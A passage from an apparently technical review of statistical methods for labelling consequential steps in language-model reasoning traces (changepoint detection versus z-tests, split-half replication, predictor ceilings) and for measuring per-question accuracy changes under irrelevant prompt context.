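where 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% power. At a rate of one half, this formula produces the figures of 0.28 for 50 rollouts and 392 rollouts for a change of 0.10. At a base rate of 0.1, the same 50 rollouts can detect a change of about 0.17.

If the researcher knew beforehand where the boundary was, two stretches of 25 points, with 1,250 rollouts each, would be enough to detect a change of 0.056. Having to search for the boundary makes a change harder to detect. At a penalty of 6, PELT found a clean jump of 0.1 in 54% of simulated series with ten points on each side, and in 96% with 25. It found a jump of 0.2 in 88% of series with only five points on each side.

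Those percentages are for finding a boundary, before the filters are applied. A true jump of exactly 0.1 passes the size filter only about one time in twenty, even with unlimited rollouts, because its observed size must exceed 0.1 by a margin. With more rollouts, the margin shrinks and the rule can label jumps closer to 0.1. Near a rate of one half, the observed jump must be at least 0.15 with ten points on each side, and at least 0.13 with 25.

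### Power and false labels

For the main comparison, Du and colleagues simulated flat series and series with one jump at a random position. A rule's false-label rate is the share of flat series in which it labels any step, and its power is the share of series with a jump in which it labels exactly the right step. The ranges below cover the four model configurations.

| Rule | Power, jump of 0.15 | Power, jump of 0.2 | Power, jump of 0.3 | Flat series with a false label |
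|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint rule with both filters | 0.46–0.54 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.96 | 0.013–0.037% |
| z-test (null: change of at most 0.1) | 0.18–0.19 | 0.38–0.42 | 0.81–0.82 | 14–25% |
| Same z-test with Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.05 | at most 0.013 | at most 0.048 | at most 0.33 | at most 0.2% |

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 responses, half of them flat and half with a single jump of 0.2. The changepoint rule would find the right step in about 375 and would probably label none of the flat ones. The uncorrected z-test would find the right step in about 200 and would falsely label 70 to 125 of the flat ones.

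The z-test raises false alarms because it makes many comparisons. Near a rate of one half, chance produces an observed change of 0.26 in only about 0.8% of comparisons, but thinking-mode responses, which have the most steps, were falsely labeled 25% of the time, the highest rate of the four configurations. Changing the threshold does not help. When Du and colleagues loosened the threshold until the z-test matched the changepoint rule's power, the test falsely labeled 46–53% of flat series.

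The Benjamini–Hochberg correction fixes the false alarms but misses most of the real jumps. If only one step in 100 has a real jump, its p-value will usually have to be below 0.05/100, or 0.0005. Near a rate of one half, that requires an observed change of about 0.43, so the correction will miss most true jumps of 0.3. Benjamini and Hochberg also saw power fall as the number of tests grew in their own simulations, which had 4 to 64 hypotheses, at least a quarter of them describing real effects. The procedure gains most over stricter corrections when real effects are common, but they are rare in reasoning traces. Even with q raised to 0.5, it did worse than the changepoint rule on jumps of 0.2 or smaller.

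Simulated rates have sampling error too. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) calculates it with the same formula as for rollouts, with n as the number of simulated datasets. Morris and colleagues complain that few simulation studies acknowledge this uncertainty, and Du and colleagues report their false-label rates without stating it. A rate of 2 in 10,000 would produce only about two false labels in 10,000 series, so the differences between configurations, from 1.3 to 3.7 in 10,000, may be noise. The gap between those rates and 14% is far too large to be noise.

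A more serious limitation is that the simulated series suit the changepoint rule. They consist of level stretches with one clean jump, as the rule assumes, while the z-test makes no assumption about the shape of the series. The results therefore show how much pooling helps when the rule's assumption holds. They are weaker evidence for PELT in particular, since another method that pooled neighbouring cuts might do about as well. The simulated counts were also generated independently, so the rates would not apply to cached replies.

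Another objection to the changepoint rule is that its size filter uses the same rollouts that determined where to put the boundary, which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls double dipping. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, explain that an ordinary z-test at a detected changepoint is invalid for this reason. The search tends to pick positions where chance has exaggerated the difference, so the test statistic does not follow its usual distribution.

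The filter uses Beta distributions instead of a z-test, but it still treats the boundary as if someone had chosen it beforehand. Du and colleagues use those distributions to calculate that only about 16 of their 7,563 labels on real responses, or 0.2%, should be false, which is probably an underestimate.

The simulations are better evidence on this point because they include the search. In one set of flat series, PELT found a boundary in 1.0% and the full procedure labelled a step in 0.03%. A harder test used series with real level changes of only 0.05, too small to count. PELT found a boundary in half of those series, and the full procedure labelled 0.22%. Double dipping therefore seems to do little harm when the rate really moves in separate jumps.

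### When the rate climbs gradually

Suppose a model's chance of reaching its answer rises from 0.30 to 0.70 over five steps, by 0.08 at each. None of the five steps is consequential by the definition above. But the changepoint rule can represent the increase only as one or more jumps between levels, so it may attribute the whole increase to a single step.

Du and colleagues simulated climbs spread over several steps and found that the rule labelled a step as consequential in 81% of series when the climb took five steps, and in 67% when it took ten. They describe this as the method's main failure. New rollouts would not expose it, because the climb is real and will appear again. A label can therefore be stable, in the narrow sense that it recurs in new rollouts, and still credit one step with a change that several steps produced.

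*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole, where abrupt changes mark new layers of rock. Methods that assume independent noise and a constant level between changes found far too many boundaries. With rollouts, the errors at neighbouring cuts are independent because each cut has its own set, but the level can still drift between jumps.

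How often this happens on real responses is uncertain. Du and colleagues tested every fitted stretch of at least five points for a trend. If the levels were constant, about 5% of the tests would be positive, but 10.6–15.2% were, so the rate drifts within some stretches.

They also looked for the staircase pattern that a gradual climb should leave. They halved the penalty to make PELT oversensitive and flagged any series with two or more consecutive jumps in the same direction, each smaller than 0.1 but totalling at least 0.15. This test flagged 2.2–6.4% of series when they measured progress towards the correct answer, and 4.2–13.0% when they measured it towards the model's own answer. The highest figure came from thinking mode.

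Du and colleagues treat these percentages as a bound on how common gradual climbs are, but the check can miss steep climbs, which can easily produce wrong labels. Each of PELT's stretches must contain at least two points, so in the example above, where the rate rises by 0.08 per step, the fitted jumps would be larger than 0.1 and the check would not flag the series.

Another of their analyses suggests that gradual change is common in thinking mode. Among the thinking model's wrong responses, 59% reached the wrong answer by what they call a gradual climb and 24% by a sudden one. For the models with thinking mode off, sudden climbs were somewhat more common (48–56%) than gradual ones (39–46%). These figures overstate the problem, because "gradual" means only that no single step accounted for half of the rise, so a response with three separate, genuine jumps could count as gradual. The share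 of climbs that would mislead the changepoint rule could lie anywhere between the two sets of figures, and labels on thinking-mode responses deserve more caution.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning shifts abruptly from exploration to convergence, which would fit the level-and-jump model better. But it tracks the language model's uncertainty over all possible answers rather than the chance of one particular answer, so it does not directly show how many steps a typical rise in that chance takes.

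A changepoint model can instead give each segment its own slope as well as its own level, so that it can represent a gradual climb as one sloping segment. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) fitted such a model to GPT-3.5's responses, resampled at individual tokens, and still found sudden changes. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when GPT-3.5 switched abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Fitting slopes to the series of Du and colleagues would be a useful check on their labels, although it would reduce statistical power somewhat because the same rollouts would have to support more estimates.

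When the simulated rate moved to a new level for three to five steps and then returned, the changepoint rule almost always labelled the steps where the rate moved. Du and colleagues consider these labels correct because each marks a change that lasted several steps. The rule never labelled a spike, in which the rate moved for a single point and immediately returned, because every stretch must contain at least two points. By Du and colleagues' definition, a large enough spike contains two consequential steps, one up and one down, so the rule misses both. They report fewer than one such spike for every 200 consequential steps in the real data.

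### What the filters discard

On the real responses, PELT detected 17,310 boundaries for the model's own answer, of which 10,061 passed the size filter and 7,563 also passed the location filter. For the correct answer, 3,600 of 10,369 passed both. Most of the remaining labels mark large changes, with a median jump of about 0.31. In simulations of clean jumps that met the location requirement, the rule picked the exact step 80% of the time for a jump of 0.10, 91% for 0.15, 97% for 0.20 and 99% for 0.30. Given the sizes of the jumps they kept, Du and colleagues estimate that 97–98% of the labels are on the right step if the jumps are clean.

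Most of the discarded boundaries probably also mark real changes. For all but one of the 17,310 boundaries, the 95% interval for the jump excluded zero. The size filter rejected 7,249 because the change was too small or the evidence that it exceeded 0.1 was too weak. The location filter then rejected about 2,500 more because they could have belonged to more than one step.

A missing label is therefore much weaker evidence than a label. Du and colleagues call a response uninformative if none of its steps is consequential, which in practice means that none has a label. A response in which the rate clearly jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 will count as uninformative if the rollouts cannot show which of two neighbouring steps caused the jump.

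This also affects comparisons between datasets. Responses to GSM8K problems have a median of 11 to 15 steps, so a jump in the middle of one has about seven points on each side. Near a rate of one half, the observed jump would have to be about 0.16 to pass the size filter. A true jump of 0.15 would usually fail, but it would usually pass in a long response with 25 points on each side. Du and colleagues found fewer responses with consequential steps on easier datasets such as GSM8K, and concluded that the written reasoning is largely superfluous on easy problems. They may be right, especially since rates on easy problems are often close to 1, where the sampling error is small and power is higher. But part of the difference could come from the shorter responses. To check, one could insert the same jumps into simulated series with each dataset's lengths and rates, and compare how many the rule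 finds.

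## Split-half replication of labels on real responses

Du and colleagues could count the changepoint rule's mistakes only in simulation, so on real responses they checked whether its labels recurred. They split their existing rollouts in half, labelled steps using one half, and looked for the same jumps in the other.

### Dividing the rollouts

The responses came from 30 problems in each of six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AIME 2026, AMC 23 (an easier competition), MATH500 and GSM8K. With thinking mode off, each of the three Qwen3 models wrote ten responses per problem, for a total of 1,800 per model. With thinking mode on, the smallest model answered only the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K problems. To save computation, Du and colleagues dropped thinking-mode responses longer than 600 steps, which left 731 of about 900.

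At every cut in a response, they randomly split the 50 rollouts into two halves of 25, A and B. They ran the whole changepoint procedure on half A, including both filters, with PELT's penalty recalibrated for 25 rollouts per cut. They then checked each selected step on half B, using the changepoint rule's own criterion. They did the same with the z-test, flagging steps on half A and retesting them on half B.

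The two halves can be compared fairly because a binomial count can be split into two independent binomial counts with the same underlying rate. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) develops this idea for a wide family of distributions, and *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) uses it for counts and for differences between two rates. The split works even if the researcher has kept only the totals. For a cut with 26 hits in 50 rollouts, one can shuffle 26 ones and 24 zeros and deal 25 to each half. Over repeated sampling, the total varies by chance, and an unusually high count in half A makes a high count in half B neither more nor less likely. The halves are dependent only when the total is held fixed, because half B's count is then the total minus half A's.

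Each half also has its own rollouts for both the cut before a step and the cut after it, so the halves do not share a baseline.

Researchers with only one measurement per time point have to split the series instead. *Tractable Algorithms for Changepoint Detection in Player Performance Metrics* (2025) looks for a change in an athlete's form using the odd-numbered observations and tests it on the even-numbered ones. Jewell and colleagues found that the same split made an ordinary z-test valid again, but that the search detected fewer true changes because it had half the data. Splitting the rollouts also reduces power, but it keeps every cut in both halves, which matters for a rule that has to identify the exact step.

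### How often the labels recur

The table gives results for each model and both kinds of advantage. Effect retention is the size of the effect on half B divided by its size on half A.

| Model | Advantage towards | Labelled steps | Changepoint labels that recur | z-test flags that recur | Changepoint effect retention | z-test effect retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | correct answer | 800 | 98.8% | 23.8% | 0.96 | 0.37 |
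| 1.7B | own answer | 2,425 | 98.9% | 30.3% | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 4B | correct answer | 1,614 | 98.7% | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 4B | own answer | 2,435 | 98.4% | 28.9% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 8B | correct answer | 900 | 98.3% | 19.1% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 8B | own answer | 2,021 | 98.7% | 26.9% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 1.7B, thinking | correct answer | 304 | 96.6% | 9.9% | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 1.7B, thinking | own answer | 617 | 97.1% | 10.3% | 0.96 | 0.15 |

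The changepoint labels almost always recur. The direction of the jump agrees in more than 98% of cases, and a jump of 0.31 on half A typically measures about 0.29 or 0.30 on half B. Most z-test flags do not recur. Their direction agrees in only 51–69% of cases, where chance would give about 50%, and their size shrinks by 41–85%.

Model size makes little difference to the changepoint rule's replication rate. Thinking mode lowers that rate by about two percentage points, but it cuts the z-test's rate to a third of its value for the same model without thinking. In the simulations, too, the z-test raised the most false alarms on thinking-mode responses.

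The counts of labelled steps come from all 50 rollouts, with a penalty of 6 for every dataset. Du and colleagues do not report how many steps half A selected, so readers cannot put error bars on the percentages. The labels are also clustered, with several in one response and ten responses to each problem, so they carry less information than the same number of independent labels. Neither limitation could explain the difference between 98% and 30%.

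The two rules agree on the strong jumps. Du and colleagues found at least one z-test flag within one step of 86–93% of the changepoint labels, so the labels are not an artefact of fitting level stretches to the data. But the z-test flagged three to ten times as many steps as the changepoint rule labelled, and only 10–35% of its flags fell within one step of a label.

To find out what the remaining flags were, Du and colleagues counted those inside stretches that the changepoint rule had fitted as flat, using the smallest model's non-thinking responses to AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K. The count was 1.17 times the number in matched simulated data that contained only noise. If the simulation is right, about 85% of these flags are noise, and the other 15% reflect real movement in the rate. They attribute the excess to drift within stretches.

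This model has roughly two stray flags for every labelled step, so that 15% could mean up to three real changes go unlabelled for every ten that get a label. Many of them are probably smaller than 0.1, and the rule should ignore changes that small.

It is not entirely clear which z-test produced these figures. Du and colleagues used the stricter null, a change of at most 0.1, in the simulations, but they do not specify the null for the split-half replication. They describe the overlap test only as uncorrected, meaning without the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The number of flags suggests that the overlap figures use the ordinary null of no change. About 0.5% of thinking-mode steps have a self-advantage label, so ten flags per label would mean about 5% of all steps are flagged. The ordinary test flags about that many by chance, whereas the stricter test would flag fewer than 1% when the rate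 is near one half. The replication figures could have come from either test.

### What a failed replication proves

Du and colleagues conclude that the changepoint labels measure a stable property of the response and that most z-test flags do not replicate in a second draw. Both conclusions are true of their data. But real changes often fail a second test too, so the z-test's replication rate is not the share of its flags that are real.

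Suppose a step raises the rate from 0.4 to 0.6. With 25 rollouts on each side, the difference has a standard error of 0.14, so an ordinary z-test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of about 0.28. The jump will pass about 30% of the time, or about 17% under the stricter null. If every flag on half A marked a real jump of this size, the replication rate would be 30% or lower, which is about what Du and colleagues found for the non-thinking models.

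The loss of effect size is better evidence, but it has a similar weakness. A true jump of 0.2 is flagged on half A only when chance exaggerates it, so the flagged jumps would average about 0.36 on half A and 0.20 on half B, a retention of about 0.55. The z-test's best retention, 0.59 for the 4B model, is therefore compatible with flags that are all real but overstated, while its worst, 0.15, is too low to fit that explanation.

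Sign agreement separates the two explanations best. A real jump of 0.2 would keep its direction on half B about nine times in ten, even though it usually failed the test, while a false flag would keep its direction only about half the time. The observed agreement of 51–69% is therefore too low for all the flags to be real jumps of this size. At these rates, 69% agreement implies that a little under half of the flags are real, and 51% implies that almost none are. These shares are rough, partly because Du and colleagues do not say how they counted ties, which are common with 25 rollouts. They also give sign agreement only as a range, so readers cannot match the values to particular models. Still, the data support their view that many z-test flags are noise, more firmly for thinking mode than for the rest.

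The comparison also favours the changepoint rule because Du and colleagues judge each method by its own criterion. On half B, the z-test again has 25 rollouts on each side of a step. The changepoint rule pools whole stretches, so with ten cuts on each side it has 250 rollouts per side. The same jump from 0.4 to 0.6 would then pass the size filter about 74% of the time, and with 25 cuts on each side about 97% of the time. Part of the gap between the two replication rates therefore reflects how much data each rule uses in the second test. A fairer comparison would apply the same criterion to both methods, for example by using pooled stretches on half B to measure all the steps that either method selected on half A.

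Replication of 97–99% is higher than one might expect, because a jump that barely passed the size filter on half A has at best an even chance of passing it again on half B. Either very few labels were near the threshold, which is possible since most of the labelled jumps are large, or the check on half B was looser than the full set of filters. Du and colleagues do not describe the check in enough detail to tell which.

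A rule can also replicate perfectly and still be useless. For example, a rule that labelled the third step of every response as important would score 100%. Similarly, when the changepoint rule misplaces labels on gradual climbs, the same misplaced labels can appear in both halves.

A high replication rate also doesn't show how many steps were missed, because only the selected steps are tested again. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 would probably push replication even closer to 100% while leaving most consequential steps unlabeled. One could look for misses by running the full procedure separately on each half and counting the steps selected in only one.

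In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for a simpler label. They called a mathematics problem "hard" if a small model solved it in no more than 10% of samples, and they labelled 1,023 problems twice, using separate samples from the same model. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of problems in both "hard" sets divided by the number in at least one. With 32 samples per problem, the index was 0.80. If the two sets are the same size, about 89% of the problems in one are also in the other. With 128 samples per problem, the index rose to 0.88, or about 93%.

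These labels replicate far better than the z-test flags, even though they came from a plain threshold on unpooled counts. Hard problems were common (292 of 1,023 in the 128-rollout evaluation). Disagreements were concentrated near the threshold, and most problems were far from it. A replication rate, like reliability, therefore depends on the items as well as the rule.

Chakma and colleagues also showed how to predict the replication rate. They estimated the distribution of true solve rates across the problems and used it to calculate the expected agreement between two sets of samples of any size. For eight rollouts per problem, the calculation gives a Jaccard index of 0.63, and reaching 0.90 would take about 242 rollouts. Before collecting the data, they predicted 0.81 for 40 rollouts and 0.84 for 64. The measured values were 0.85 and 0.87, both inside the stated intervals. A similar calculation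 for the z-test flags, using realistic jump sizes, would show how much of the flags' poor replication is due to low power.

Splitting the rollouts is useful for checking a labelling rule, but the final labels should use all the rollouts together, as those of Du and colleagues do. Chakma and colleagues tested the alternative of keeping only the labels that appear in every part of the data, with a fixed budget of 128 rollouts per problem. Applying the threshold once to all 128 gave a Jaccard index of 0.88, while requiring a problem to count as hard in each of four blocks of 32 gave 0.79.

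### A ceiling for models that predict the labels

Du and colleagues wanted to know whether the text of a reasoning step shows how much the step matters. They had language models predict which steps had labels, and used the two halves to estimate how well any predictor could do.

They ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). Accuracy would be a poor measure because only 1.8% of steps have labels, so a model that called every step unimportant would be right 98.2% of the time. If one flags every step above some cut-off in the ranking, precision is the share of flagged steps that have a label, and recall is the share of labelled steps that are flagged. PR-AUC is roughly the average of the precision values with the cut-off just below each labelled step. For example, if two steps out of ten have labels and a model ranks them first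 and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, which averages 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of steps with labels, here 0.018.

To estimate the ceiling, they ranked the steps by their measured advantages in one half of the rollouts and scored that ranking against two sets of labels. The conservative ceiling uses labels from the other half, so the ranking and the labels share no noise. The optimistic ceiling uses labels from all 50 rollouts, including those used for the ranking, so the same lucky draws can raise a step's rank and help it get a label, which inflates the score. The conservative ceiling was about 0.6 for the non-thinking models.

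That figure is hard to reconcile with labels that recur 98% of the time. The likely reason is noise in the ranking itself. As Du and colleagues define it, an estimated advantage compares only two neighbouring cuts, and with 25 rollouts at each, its standard error can reach 0.14. Since about 98% of steps have no label, many of them will rank above real jumps by chance. The thinking-mode results fit this explanation. Labels there recur about 97% of the time, but the ceiling is only about 0.3, because labelled steps are rarer and noise ranks more unlabelled steps above them.

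A predictor that knew every true advantage would have none of this noise and would probably score well above 0.6, but still below 1, partly because the location filter leaves some large jumps without a label. The conservative ceiling is therefore better understood as the score of a second, equally noisy measurement than as a strict limit. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a model that exceeded such a ceiling. When the researchers ranked survey questions by ideological differences in the answers, two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.35, while a fine-tuned model's predictions, which had no sampling noise of their own, correlated with a half at 0.47.

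Ceilings of this kind still help in judging a weak predictor. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asked which mathematics problems a model would get better at after further training. The study compared 18 trained versions of two small models and split the training runs, rather than the rollouts, into halves. The ceiling for a correlation was about 0.9 on both models, so the runs largely agreed on which problems improved. Signals available before training, such as the model's existing pass rate, explained only 30% and 24% of the explainable variance.

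Duan also measured how much a shared baseline can matter on real data. Every run's gain was its pass rate minus the same estimate of the original model's pass rate. When he used separate estimates for the two sides of each comparison, the ceilings fell from 0.89 and 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.84.

The untrained judges tested by Du and colleagues scored far below the ceiling of 0.6. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step, and rated the step's advantage between −1 and 1. On held-out problems from the five benchmarks used to train the critics described below, scores rose from 0.021 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.065 for the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than three times chance but about a ninth of the ceiling. The best judge scored 0.080 on AMC 23, which they kept out of training. Scoring each step by the change in a judge's estimated probability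 of the final answer did no better than chance at any model size.

Training helped a good deal. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models as critics, which estimate after each step the chance of reaching the response's own final answer, and took the change between steps as the predicted advantage. On the held-out problems, the critics scored 0.28–0.30 for incorrect responses, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065–0.10 for correct ones, or 10–20% of the ceiling. The ceilings for the two groups are similar, so noisy labels can't explain the difference.

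The contrast is sharper among the critics' most confident predictions. Of the top 50 steps in 10,000 (0.5%), about 28 to 30 would have labels in incorrect responses, close to the conservative ceiling of about 31. In correct responses, only four to eight would, compared with a ceiling of 36. On the 8B model's incorrect responses, the largest critics reached a precision of 0.63–0.64, above the conservative ceiling of 0.57. A predictor without sampling noise can exceed this ceiling.

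Du and colleagues suggest that the critics' success on incorrect responses may be partly spurious, because the steps that matter in those responses are often the ones that announce the final answer, which are easy to recognise. The contrast between correct and incorrect responses applies only to advantage towards the model's own answer. For advantage towards the correct answer, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to chance, although they did worse overall.

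The low scores on correct responses suggest that the text contains little information about which steps matter, although a better critic might find more. The model's internal activity may be a better source. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports that this activity contains more information about which steps are important than the tokens do, but it defines importance by whether a step can be removed, which is not the same as advantage.

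## Split-half tests of changes in individual answers

Researchers often alter a prompt and measure how much the model's chance of a correct answer changes on each question. Like the advantage of a reasoning step, this change is a difference between two noisy rates. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether irrelevant text before a question changes the model's chance of answering it correctly. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4 worked out that 22 / 2 + 9 is 20, but after a long passage of made-up words it added 11 and 9 and got 19. On another question, it was right only with the made-up words. Either difference could be due to chance, so the comparison needs many samples of each question.

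### Steady averages, unsteady questions

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others. For the irrelevant text, they strung together random sequences of three to eight letters, leaving out any common in English. They made ten of these passages, or contexts, each 10,000 tokens long.

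Each model answered every question 20 times without a context and twice after each of the ten contexts, all at temperature 1.0. Both conditions therefore have 20 samples. Most models ran without reasoning, and those that could not turn it off ran at the lowest setting. The change for a question is

Δ = average success rate over the ten contexts − success rate without a context

Zhang and colleagues summarise these changes in two ways. Instability is the average size of Δ, ignoring its sign. The tail loss, which they call worst-tail degradation, is the average fall among the 10% of questions with the largest falls.

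GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, but its success rate on the 50 MMLU-Pro questions with the largest declines dropped by an average of 20.6 points. Most of the other models' overall accuracy was also steady. Exceptions included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

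Sampling noise alone can produce a steady average and large changes on individual questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, and the contexts have no effect. With 20 samples per condition, the two rates for a question will differ by about 12.5 points on average. The rises and falls cancel in the overall accuracy but not in the instability, because absolute changes are never negative. Noise inflates the tail loss even more, because the tail consists of the questions with the largest falls. The worst 50 questions would appear to lose an average of about 28 points.

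On real benchmarks, most of the noise comes from the minority of questions that a model gets right only some of the time, so noise can look like a real effect on a few vulnerable questions. Zhang and colleagues report that the most improved and most degraded tenths of questions account for 88.3% of the total absolute change on MMLU-Pro. But their noise estimates imply that these tenths would account for about 95% of the change by chance alone, so this concentration is not evidence that the contexts matter.

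### Subtracting a noise floor or splitting the samples

Zhang and colleagues' main correction is a bootstrap noise floor, which estimates how large the instability and tail loss would be if the contexts had no effect. For each question, they draw a fake baseline group and ten fake context groups, with replacement, from the 20 answers given without a context. Because all the groups come from the same pool, any difference between them is noise. They compute the instability and tail loss for these groups, repeat the process 1,000 times, and subtract the average results from the observed ones. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the floor for the tail loss is 10.6 points, which leaves 10.0 of the original 20.6.

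Their second correction splits the samples. They randomly divide the 20 baseline answers into two halves, B₁ and B₂, and the 20 answers with contexts into C₁ and C₂. This gives two separate estimates of each question's change:

d₁ = mean(C₁) − mean(B₁)
d₂ = mean(C₂) − mean(B₂)

They pick the worst tenth of questions by d₁ and measure their loss by d₂, then swap the roles and average the two results. They repeat this over 200 random splits. The luck that helped put a question in the tail doesn't affect its measured loss. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the split-sample tail loss is 12.0 points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 18.4.

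The table gives the MMLU-Pro results for all eight models. The losses and changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Average change | Observed tail loss | Noise floor | Observed minus floor | Split-sample tail loss | Split-half correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 | 23.5 | 0.77 |
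| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 29.9 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 35.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 26.3 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 0.87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 27.8 | 12.5 | 15.3 | 18.5 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 25.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 0.87 |

The split-sample figure is higher for every model here, and in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The main reason is that subtracting the floor removes too much when some effects are real. If a question's success rate truly falls from 80% to 30%, noise is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it, so the measured fall is right on average. But the floor still includes the noise this question would contribute if its success rate had not changed. Real losses also take up places in the tail that chance results would otherwise fill, so selection inflates the observed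 tail by less than the floor implies.

If the true changes and the noise were both normally distributed, with spreads that reproduce the observed 20.6 and the floor of 10.6, the tenth of questions with the largest true losses would lose 17.7 points on average. The split-sample method would estimate this loss at about 13.5 points, and subtracting the floor would give 10.0. The real changes are not normally distributed, so only the ranking of these figures should carry over.

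The split-sample figure is also below 17.7, because the worst questions are harder to identify from half the data. But it is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the selected questions. On average, those questions cannot have lost more than the true worst tenth, so the figure is a cautious estimate of the tail loss. Zhang and colleagues report the subtracted figures as their main results but acknowledge that these are not unbiased estimates of the effect.

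The bootstrap also sometimes makes the floor too low. A question with a latent success rate of 97% will be answered correctly in all 20 baseline samples more than half the time, and the bootstrap will then assign it no noise. Errors of this kind make the subtracted figures larger, so they can't explain why those figures are smaller.

Zhang and colleagues' tests on open models provide separate evidence that the effect is real. They fixed the opening words of the answer and read off the probability the model gave to the correct option letter, which involves no sampling. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B still had a tail loss of 40.7 points, with contexts of only 1,000 tokens. This method measures the model's immediate choice of letter, whereas the main experiment let models explain their answers. Reasoning seems to reduce the effect considerably.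 When GPT-4.1 had to think step by step, its tail loss on MMLU-Pro, after subtracting the floor, fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

### What a correlation of zero can show

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the contexts affect the same questions in different models. They correlated the changes for every pair of models, and the average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Taken alone, this result could mean either that different models are vulnerable on different questions or that the measured changes are too noisy to correlate with anything.

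The split-half correlations between d₁ and d₂ distinguish these explanations. They average 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. After the Spearman–Brown correction, the reliability of the changes on MMLU-Pro is at least 0.75 for every model. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models' changes would therefore appear as at least 0.22 under the attenuation formula. No such correlation appears, so the affected questions differ from model to model.

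This argument is weaker where the changes are less reliable. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b has an observed instability of 6.6 points and a noise floor of 5.3, so most of the apparent change is noise. Its split-half correlation is only 0.22, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 0.32. A true correlation of 0.30 between these two models would appear as about 0.13, which could easily be indistinguishable from zero with 190 questions.

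The questions that degrade most overlap between models slightly more than chance predicts. On MMLU-Pro, two models share on average about 17% of the tenth of questions that degrade most for each, compared with 10% for random sets. This overlap could arise even if the contexts affect the models differently, because questions of medium difficulty have more room to change and more noise, and models partly agree on which questions those are.

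### Reliable scores and unreliable changes

A split-half test of changes has to measure the reliability of the changes themselves. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) studied how answers change between model versions, but calculated the reliability of each version's scores. He gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and sampled each question ten times. He applied the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved. It divides a change in score by the standard error of the difference, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

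Splitting the ten samples in half gave a reliability of about 0.97 for both Llama versions. But questions that are hard for one version of a model are mostly hard for another, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the true variance and none of the noise. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.90 and have equal variances, the changes in score have a reliability of only about 0.70.

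A more serious problem is that Cacioli used one standard error for every question, which was 0.085 for the Llama pair. That value is low because, on more than half of the questions, each version was always right or always wrong. The stated threshold for a reliable change was 0.167, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten would count as reliable. But for a question that both versions answer correctly half the time, the standard error is about 0.22, and a difference of two or more correct answers occurs by chance about half the time.

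Cacioli found reliable changes on more than a fifth of the questions for each pair. Many of these must be real, since the median flagged change was 0.50 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen, although he measured those sizes on the same samples that flagged the questions. He also compared the counts with those he got after shuffling the version labels. For Qwen, the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts was 299 questions in each direction, the same as if each of the 560 flagged changes had been given a random direction. The shuffle therefore probably tested whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations rather than whether the changes exceeded noise. A better test, which needs no new data, would flag questions on five samples per version and measure the change on the other five.

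### How shared samples create false associations

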